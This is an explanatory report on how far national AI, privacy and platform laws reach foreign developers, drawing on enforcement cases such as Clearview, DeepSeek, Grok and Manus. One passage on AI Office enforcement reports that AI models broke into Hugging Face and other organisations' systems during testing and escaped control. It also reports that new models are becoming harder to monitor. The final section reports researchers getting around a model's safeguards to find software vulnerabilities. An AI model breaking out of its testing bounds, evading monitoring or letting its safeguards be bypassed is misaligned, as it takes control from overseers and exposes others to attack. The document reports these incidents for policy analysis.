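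3. Under *Recital 97*, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

So if Halden's engineers in Dublin used an unreleased coding agent, Halden would have placed the underlying model on the EU market. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would perversely cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

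Step 3 is the step most open to challenge, because it rests on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret an act's articles, but a recital can't override them. The same recital exempts models used in "purely internal processes" if those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, which could mean that frontier models never get the exemption.

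The Commission has largely taken the view that the law covers models a company uses only internally. Its examples include such a model if what the company supplies to outsiders depends on that use, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. If Halden used an unreleased model to screen European users' conversations for abuse, the model would very likely be covered.

For a developer based abroad, step 2 matters as much as step 3, since step 2 requires use *in the Union*. If only Halden's American staff could use the coding agent, step 2 would not be met. Pistillo suggests that the output rule might still apply when a company sends an internal system's research results to colleagues in Europe. But that rule covers systems, so extending it to the duties on models would require a further argument. Halden could probably keep an unreleased model outside the Act by keeping it away from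 both its European staff and its European service. It is unclear whether a model that only helps to write the next chatbot is "essential" for providing that chatbot.

Developers might also rely on the Act's two research exemptions, but both look narrow. One covers models and systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose model that also writes the company's software has more than one purpose, so it probably does not qualify. The other covers research and testing on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service, so it does not cover the work that the finished model does.

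The Act doesn't define scientific research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a chemical a year, while product-oriented research includes improving a production process. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers could study it, but not a model that improved the company's training methods. He concedes that scale is a poor guide, since CERN's particle collider is used for scientific research despite its size. He also concedes that the GDPR treats privately funded research as scientific.

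Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers models kept in-house, while Andrš warns companies not to assume that it doesn't. Under the current texts, the Act seems more likely than not to cover these models if staff in the EU use them, but coverage seems doubtful otherwise.

Even if the law covers a purely internal model, regulators might not learn much about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that under the Code of Practice, a provider must submit a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, the main document is a general safety framework, and an outsider would have little way of knowing that the model exists.

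### Privacy law in the EU

The GDPR uses different tests, set out in Article 3. If a company has an EU establishment, the law covers any processing of personal data "in the context of the activities" of that establishment, wherever the processing happens. The Court of Justice read that phrase broadly in its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment. Google's Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising, but the advertising paid for the search engine that Google ran from the United States, so EU privacy law covered the search engine too.

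By the same logic, a Dublin office that only sold subscriptions could bring the user data Halden handles in Texas under the GDPR. It is less certain that the GDPR would also cover the original training run, since Halden might have trained the model before it had anything to sell in Europe. Regulators would probably argue that the sales and the training are parts of one business.

The GDPR applies to a company with no EU establishment if it processes the data of people in the EU in connection with offering them goods or services, or with monitoring their behaviour there. The offer can be free, but the company must intend to serve people in the EU, and merely having a website they can open isn't enough. The student with the VPN would therefore also be a weak basis for applying the GDPR. A company covered by these rules must appoint a representative in the EU under Article 27, unless its processing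 is occasional, low-risk and doesn't involve sensitive data on a large scale. A company whose chatbot has regular users in the EU wouldn't qualify for this exception.

### Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to activities abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users. On its face, this is broader than the EU's test for models, because the developer need not have supplied anything in Korea. A foreign company without a Korean address must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year (roughly $700 million), revenue of 10 billion won from AI services (roughly $7 million), or a million average daily users in Korea. The largest American developers pass the first threshold on their worldwide revenue alone. The Act's safety and risk management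 duties start at 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. They expressly exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there, so the dispute over internal models doesn't arise. The measures cover DeepSeek's service for mainland users and would cover OpenAI's if it offered one. They don't require a local representative, but China's Personal Information Protection Law requires foreign companies to have one if they handle the data of people in China in order to serve them. In practice, a foreign company would also need licences that are hard to get without a Chinese entity.

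The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Existing regulators apply existing laws to AI, and the AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The main law with extraterritorial reach is the UK version of the GDPR, which kept the EU law's territorial test and the requirement to appoint a local representative after Brexit. A developer without a UK office may therefore need one representative for the EU and another for the UK. The Online Safety Act also covers some chatbots, such as those that let users share content with one another or search the web, if they have a significant number of UK users or target the UK market.

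### American states and federal pre-emption

A developer based outside the United States may also have to follow the laws of individual American states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute has no clause on territory. California courts presume that the state's laws don't apply to conduct elsewhere, so a Paris developer with no Californian staff or users would have a good defence, but that defence would be poor if it sold its model to Californians.

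New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act explicitly covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Large developers must also register with the state, which California doesn't require.

Both states' laws expressly cover internal use, so they are clearer than EU law on the question Pistillo examines. Developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and send the state quarterly summaries. The laws' weak point is that some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", a word that neither law defines, as Kwon and Casper observe.

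The EU's regime covers more models, risks and harms than any American state law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. For example, the EU would presume that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, but the model would fall below California's threshold.

A federal law could pre-empt, or override, the state rules altogether. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would pre-empt existing and future state rules.

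By June 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and states were still legislating. Illinois had approved a bill, SB 315, that requires outside evaluation of frontier models, which neither California nor New York does. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so a developer has to treat California's SB 53 as binding unless Congress or a court displaces it.

### What moving the seat would change

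The table assumes that a developer moves only its seat and keeps its staff, servers and users where they are.

| Law | What triggers it | Would moving the seat avoid it? | Local representative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act: models | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | No | Required of providers outside the EU, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
| EU AI Act: systems | Placing a system on the EU market or putting it into service there; use of its output in the EU | No | Required of non-EU providers of high-risk systems |
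| GDPR | Processing linked to an EU establishment; offering services to people in the EU or monitoring them | No | Required if the company has no EU establishment, with a narrow exception |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Effects on the Korean market or Korean users | No | Required above any of three thresholds, if the company has no Korean address |
| China's Interim Measures | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | No | Not under the measures, but required under privacy law |
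| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, with some link to California | No | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model at least partly in New York | No | Not required, but large developers must register |
| UK GDPR | Same tests as the GDPR, applied to the UK | No | Required if the company has no UK establishment, with a narrow exception |

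## Can a regulator enforce its rules on a developer with no presence in its territory?

A regulator can rarely collect a fine from a developer that keeps no money or property in its territory, because foreign courts seldom enforce another state's penalties. It can often still put pressure on the developer through companies that do have a local presence, such as internet providers and app stores. This works on developers that want to keep the market, but has little effect on those that don't, or on a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

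### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as a series of escalating steps, from asking questions to taking a model off the market, each backed by fines.

The AI Office starts by requesting information. It can ask for technical documentation, training summaries and anything else it needs to judge whether a provider complies.

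If the provider's answers aren't enough, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can also do this after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Under the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. European officials can't enter Halden's data centre in Texas, but they don't need to if Halden has to give them remote access.

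Before August, the EU depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. It spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Next, under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to meet its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, which often end in a similar bargain.

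The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence, at first sight, shows an infringement. Those measures can include keeping a model off the market.

As a last step, the Commission can fine a provider that broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages.

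The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is the flat €15 million, which is more than 3 percent of their turnover. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, it is 30 percent.

*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, sets the same 3 percent ceiling on fines for withholding information or access as for breaching the main duties, so a developer can't reduce its maximum fine by hiding evidence. The text doesn't support Christoph's claim that the ceiling for withholding information or access is only 1 percent, or €7.5 million.

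A developer would also find it hard to wait out a fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose one. Each formal step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if the case goes to court. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine. Each attempt to collect restarts this second period, and the regulation doesn't limit how often this can happen. A developer that refused to pay might therefore have to keep its assets out of Europe indefinitely.

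### What the AI Office has done so far

Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, "Simple request for information" and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed only that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said that others got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The safety questions covered:

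- how developers protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' advice;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission separately asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of training content or had not answered its informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and then fine the company if it still doesn't answer.

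In October the Commission turned to that summer's security incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three other organisations during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

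Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised on 14 October. The models escaped during testing, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission won't police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both positions. The Commission reportedly compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

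Scannell has the stronger argument on the wording. Korea's AI law covers activities abroad that affect the Korean market, but the EU's Act has no such general test. The Commission would do better to rely on models that the two companies already sell in Europe. The companies have risk assessment and cybersecurity duties for those models, and a breakout may be evidence that a company did not meet them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market when it escaped, the testing exemption would be a weaker defence.

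Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced any finding of a breach or any fine against a provider of a general-purpose model.

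The office is small for the job. Stan puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports slightly different figures from a Commission official: 145 staff in total, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, argues that so small a staff should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. Christoph adds that few outside experts are qualified to evaluate those models, so the Commission can't easily fix the shortage by hiring.

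### Collecting a fine

If Halden refused to pay an EU fine, the Commission could enforce it without first suing the company, because the EU treaties require national courts in every member state to enforce Commission decisions that impose fines. The Commission could seek Halden's European bank accounts, its shares in the Dublin subsidiary and any money that European customers owed the company.

It is harder to say whether the Commission could collect a fine from the subsidiary's own money, because the fine falls on the provider, which is normally the Delaware parent. In competition law, the EU's Court of Justice can treat a parent and its subsidiary as a single business, and the Commission would probably argue for the same approach here.

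Suppose instead that Halden had closed its Dublin office and emptied its European accounts. The Commission would then need an American court, and American courts don't usually enforce foreign fines. The US Supreme Court stated this principle in 1825. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), it defined a penalty as a judgment that punishes a wrong against the public rather than compensating a private person. Most US states have since adopted a model statute on foreign money judgments that does not cover fines or penalties.

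English courts follow a similar rule, and the 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments excludes administrative matters. Courts everywhere give broadly the same reason, which is that a fine is an exercise of government power, and a court that collected one for a foreign state would be helping that state govern abroad. The court would also have to decide which foreign policies deserved its help. In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech is a further obstacle to enforcing foreign rules on what a service may publish.

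The rule doesn't protect a developer from every foreign judgment. If European users sued Halden for compensation and won, a Texas court would be more likely to enforce their award than a fine from the Commission, because the award would not be a penalty.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is the clearest case of a company that didn't pay foreign regulators' fines. The American company collected billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces a search engine for them. Regulators in four EU countries fined it under the GDPR. Italy, Greece and France imposed €20 million each in 2022, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its order. The total is €95.7 million, and there is no public record of Clearview paying any of it.

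Clearview told the Dutch authority that it had no place of business and no customers in the EU, so the GDPR did not apply and the fine was unenforceable. It was probably wrong about the GDPR, which also covers foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour in the EU, but the authority has not been able to collect the fine. The authority said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable. This might work where the fine did not, since a director may want to travel to Europe.

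Clearview fought the case in the United Kingdom, where the Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the decision in October 2023, holding that Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities fall outside UK data protection law. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that the exclusion protects foreign governments, not a private company that sells to them, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal. The Commissioner had won on jurisdiction after more than three years, but the ruling did not enable the regulator to seize any of Clearview's assets.

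Regulators had more success acting against Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using the service unlawfully. The police were subject to Swedish law, so Clearview's location didn't matter. American courts could also enforce their orders against Clearview itself. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database.

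### Ofcom and 4chan

A dispute between Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and 4chan, an American discussion site, raises the same question, though 4chan isn't an AI developer. Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act in June 2025 and asked 4chan for its assessment of the risks from illegal content. 4chan did not provide it, and in October 2025 Ofcom fined the site £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 Ofcom added fines of about £500,000, mostly because 4chan had no age checks. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay.

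In August 2025, 4chan and the operator of Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. The companies asked the court to declare that Ofcom's demands had no force in the United States, partly because they violated American free speech rights. Ofcom argued that it was immune from the suit because it is a public body of a foreign state.

The lawsuit's outcome would change less than its publicity suggests. If Ofcom is immune, it avoids the lawsuit but still cannot collect its fines in America. If 4chan wins, Ofcom keeps its powers in Britain, which include asking a British court to order payment and advertising companies to stop serving a site, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom imposed its fines without using those powers, and a site with no British assets had little reason to fear the fines alone.

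### DeepSeek in Italy, Germany and Korea

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The two Chinese companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and, on 30 January, ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data.

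By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. New users could no longer install it, but it stayed on phones that already had it, and people in Italy could still reach the chatbot's website for some time after the order. DeepSeek cooperated more with Italy's competition authority, which investigated whether it warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. Changing some text was enough to satisfy that authority, but DeepSeek would have had to accept European privacy law to satisfy the Garante.

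Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, used EU platform law to try to get DeepSeek's apps removed from the German app stores. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to stop its unlawful transfers of German users' data to China or withdraw the apps itself. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act required the two companies to review her notice promptly and decide what to do, but didn't oblige them to agree with her. Neither announced a removal at the time. Kamp could have fined DeepSeek, but she would have had as little chance of collecting the fine as the authorities that fined Clearview.

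South Korea got a better result with the same method. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app there on the privacy regulator's recommendation. The company appointed a local representative and admitted that it had partly neglected Korean law. The app returned in April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy terms. Korea offered to let the app back into the stores in return for modest concessions, which may explain why DeepSeek cooperated there and not in Italy.

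### Grok

Blocking a service can quickly change the behaviour of a company that wants its users back, as it did with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok on the social network X to make sexualised images of real women, and in some cases of children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and would block such images wherever they were illegal. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later that month, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February.

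Other pressures probably also contributed alongside the blocks. Ofcom had opened an investigation of X on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one of xAI two days later, and there was a public outcry in several of X's largest markets. But none of the three Asian governments had to collect a fine or win a case abroad.

European authorities could do more because X has an Irish subsidiary and an office in Paris. The Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In February, French prosecutors searched the Paris office, which they could not have done if it had been in Texas. The EU also changed the AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse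 material.

A developer with no office in a country may still be exposed there if another part of its group has one. In 2024, after X had closed its Brazilian office and refused to name a legal representative, Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes blocked the network. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, and had about 18 million reais (over $3 million) taken from X's and Starlink's accounts to pay X's fines. X named a representative, paid the rest and came back after about five weeks. Many lawyers criticised the seizure because Starlink and X were then separate companies whose common link was Elon Musk. SpaceX now owns both X and xAI, the developer of Grok, so a court would find it easier to treat the businesses as one.

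### Levers that don't need a foreign court

Each of these levers works by making a local company act against the developer.

| Lever | Who has to act | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking | Internet providers | Users can get around it with a VPN |
| App stores | Apple and Google | The website still works, and so do apps already on phones |
| Cloud hosts | Companies whose servers run the model or deliver the service | The developer can move to a host outside the country |
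| Payment firms | Banks and card networks | No effect on a free service |
| Local customers | Businesses and public bodies that use the model | No effect on private individuals |

Payment controls have worked well against foreign companies that want to stay respectable. In 2006 the United States barred payment firms from handling money for unlawful online gambling. PartyGaming, which was based in Gibraltar and listed in London, stopped taking American customers' bets as soon as the law was signed, although Americans provided most of its revenue. Some privately owned rivals kept taking bets for years by disguising the payments.

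Business customers may give a regulator its strongest leverage over a frontier developer abroad. If the Commission asked Halden to withdraw a model and Halden refused, banks and manufacturers in Europe would probably stop using it long before anyone blocked the website, because their lawyers would tell them to. A developer that earns most of its money from companies is therefore easier for a foreign regulator to discipline than one with a free app.

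Intermediaries sometimes refuse to block a service. In January 2026 Italy's communications regulator fined Cloudflare, an American company that speeds up and protects websites, more than €14 million for refusing to block pirate sites. Cloudflare's chief executive threatened to remove its servers from Italy. Blocking can also hurt the country's own businesses and residents, who lose the service. Losing a leading AI model, which many companies rely on to run their software, would do far more harm than losing a discussion forum.

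### Why downloadable weights escape

Most of these measures depend on the developer continuing to supply something. A developer that publishes its model's weights supplies them once. After that, anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines without an app, an account or a payment to the developer, and can share the copy with others.

When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, the weights of the company's R1 model were already on Hugging Face under a licence that let anyone use and modify them. The Garante's order did not affect those copies. It didn't need to in order to protect personal data, because someone who runs R1 on a computer in Milan sends no data to China. But the copies remain a problem for a regulator worried about what the model can do, such as help with a cyberattack. The AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider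 to recall a model, but no provider could recall weights that have already been published.

Once a model's weights are public, regulators can ask the sites that host them to take them down. Hugging Face, which has staff in Paris, would probably have to comply. This would make the model harder to find, though copies would survive elsewhere. Regulators can also act against companies that build products from the model, which have legal duties of their own and are easier to find than copies of a file. The best chance to enforce the rules is before release, while one company still controls the weights. But if that company is abroad and has no European business to protect, the EU has very little to threaten it with.

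### American pressure on foreign regulators

An American developer facing action by a foreign regulator may also get help from its own government. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that proposed tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that single out American technology companies. That August he threatened to impose new tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations and to limit exports of American chips to them. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, warned large technology companies that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to satisfy foreign governments might break that law. A developer that applied EU or British rules worldwide could in theory be penalized in the United States for doing so.

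American pressure extended to specific companies and individuals after the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025. The US trade representative named European companies that could face restrictions in America, including the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act, and four campaigners from entering the country. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for large platforms in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports.

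Such threats have worked before. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU has said that its digital rules are not up for negotiation. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Virkkunen said in autumn 2026 that the EU would keep enforcing them while seeking an international agreement on AI safety. The EU did postpone its rules on high-risk AI systems, which Washington had criticised, but European companies had also lobbied hard for the delay, so it is difficult to say how much American pressure contributed.

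Despite American pressure, the EU kept the original date for its rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information about a month after Trump's threat over Google. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would be much more provocative, and the Commission has not yet decided whether to open proceedings that could lead to one.

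## Can a developer leave its home country's control by moving abroad?

Moving abroad does little to free a developer from its home government. Unlike a foreign regulator, which may find nothing of the developer's to act on, a home government usually has plenty, even after the move. The founders are often citizens of the home country, the engineers built the technology there, and some of the money or hardware may come from there. In 2026 China made Meta give up Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. The same year, the United States made Anthropic withdraw two new models. Anthropic hadn't tried to leave, but being based abroad would probably not have protected it from the order.

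### Manus

Manus is an AI agent that does tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. It runs on other companies' models, so its maker isn't strictly a frontier developer, but it is the closest example so far of one trying to leave its home country's control.

The business began in China, where engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, built the early version of its product. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28 percent of that company in early 2025. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023. These details come from a chronology by a Chinese disputes lawyer on the website of Chambers, a legal directory.

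Manus launched in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million from investors led by the American venture firm Benchmark. In June it moved to Singapore, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026). It took most of its Chinese staff with it and closed its operations in China. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue above $100 million.

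On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Neither company published a price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would check the deal against rules on technology exports, outbound investment and data transfers. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that two Manus executives had been advised not to leave China for the time being. The ministry said it wasn't aware of this. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to unwind it. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), this was the first publicly confirmed use of China's foreign investment security review to undo a cross-border AI deal.

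The separation took months. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems in early June, and that the founders were seeking $1 billion for a buyback. A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) described a larger plan for early investors, including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent, to help buy the company back for $2 billion.

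On 11 August Manus told users that it was leaving Meta and would delete some of their data in the process. By early September it was operating independently under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). On 8 October its parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the investment, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

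Meanwhile, the business's annualised revenue had reportedly reached about $500 million by June, five times its level when Meta bought it.

### China's legal basis

China used its Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. They cover foreign investment in China, which the country's Foreign Investment Law defines as activity there that a foreign investor carries out "directly or indirectly". The Measures also cover indirect investment, so they could apply to an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one.

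The Measures require a filing before a foreign investor takes control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. Control doesn't require a majority of the shares. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) states that sufficient influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology is enough. If the government prohibits a deal that has already closed, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal, and the law allows no appeal.

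The NDRC prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project", without naming a company. Chambers suggests that the regulator treated the early work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous project. On that reading, the work in China gave the regulator jurisdiction, and the sale prompted it to act.

This explanation is plausible but inferred, because the NDRC's one-sentence notice gave no reasons. It also did not identify which Chinese business, if any, Meta had acquired. Manus had closed its Chinese operations before the sale, so a court might well have asked what investment "in China" was left, but no Chinese court will consider the question.

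China's export controls would have been an awkward alternative to the security review, because the export catalogue covered some AI technologies, including interfaces for interacting with AI, only if they were specifically designed for Chinese or the languages of China's minorities. Zhou thinks the transfer of Manus's technology was one of the government's main concerns. If so, the gap in the catalogue may help explain why the government chose the security review.

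Manus and Meta might have done better to seek government approval before closing their deal. The review has three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and the government can clear a deal subject to conditions. Chambers advises buyers to make such approvals a condition of closing. That would have avoided the messy separation, though the government might only have refused the deal earlier.

### Singapore did not object

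At a forum in July 2026, the Singaporean minister Chee Hong Tat said that China had broken no Singaporean law, although Singapore could have protested that China was interfering with a company on its territory. He added that a technology company's home government decides, on grounds of national security, whether the company may leave for Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

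Chee also said that Singapore respects the security concerns of both China and the United States. Singapore is small and does business with both countries, so it has little reason to oppose either one over a start-up with 105 employees.

China also didn't need Singapore's help to enforce the order, because the parties complied. Meta's main apps are blocked in China, but the company earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese companies that advertise abroad. The reported travel advice, if accurate, would have put pressure on Manus's executives too. The NDRC therefore had people and business interests within its reach, which the European privacy regulators lacked against Clearview.

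### A new seat and a severed tie

Manus changed its seat and its address, but it cut its ties to China unevenly:

- **Staff.** Manus cut this tie most thoroughly. Most of its Chinese employees moved, and by December 2025 it listed staff only in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.
- **Technology.** Engineers in Beijing had built the early version. Manus could move the code, but not change where it came from.
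- **Founders.** Xiao and his team had started in China, and Xiao still owned part of the Beijing company months before the move.
- **Investors.** Benchmark brought in American money, but Manus kept Chinese backers, who later helped to buy it back.

Zhou may overstate the case in concluding that moving to Singapore "will not succeed" where the underlying business remains a Chinese strategic asset. China blocked Manus's sale to Meta, but there is no public sign that it tried to stop the company's move. Manus ran its business from Singapore for six months and took American venture capital before anyone in Beijing publicly objected. A Chinese founder might still be able to build a company abroad, or to sell it to a less provocative buyer. China has not explained its decision, and a single case doesn't show how many ties to China a company would have to cut to leave its control.

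Manus may now move back towards China because of its ties to investors. The company has considered a joint venture incorporated there, which could lead to a share listing in Hong Kong, though not before 2027. The law firm Withers (2026) notes that China's securities regulator is pushing domestic companies to list in Hong Kong directly rather than through offshore holding companies. If the regulator applied the same policy to Manus, the founders might have to move the company's seat back to China to sell shares in Hong Kong.

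The United States has also disregarded where a company is incorporated. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is a Cayman Islands company, but Congress treated it as Chinese-controlled and in 2024 required it to divest TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market. By early 2026 ByteDance had reduced its stake to just under 20 percent. The American claim to jurisdiction was easier to defend because TikTok had about 170 million users in the United States.

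### The American order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The two models share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both on 12 June.

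The order required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow way around the safeguards shouldn't justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, but government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were very strong.

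On 26 June the department let a set of American organisations, including their foreign staff, use Mythos again. Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government more access to future models before release, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

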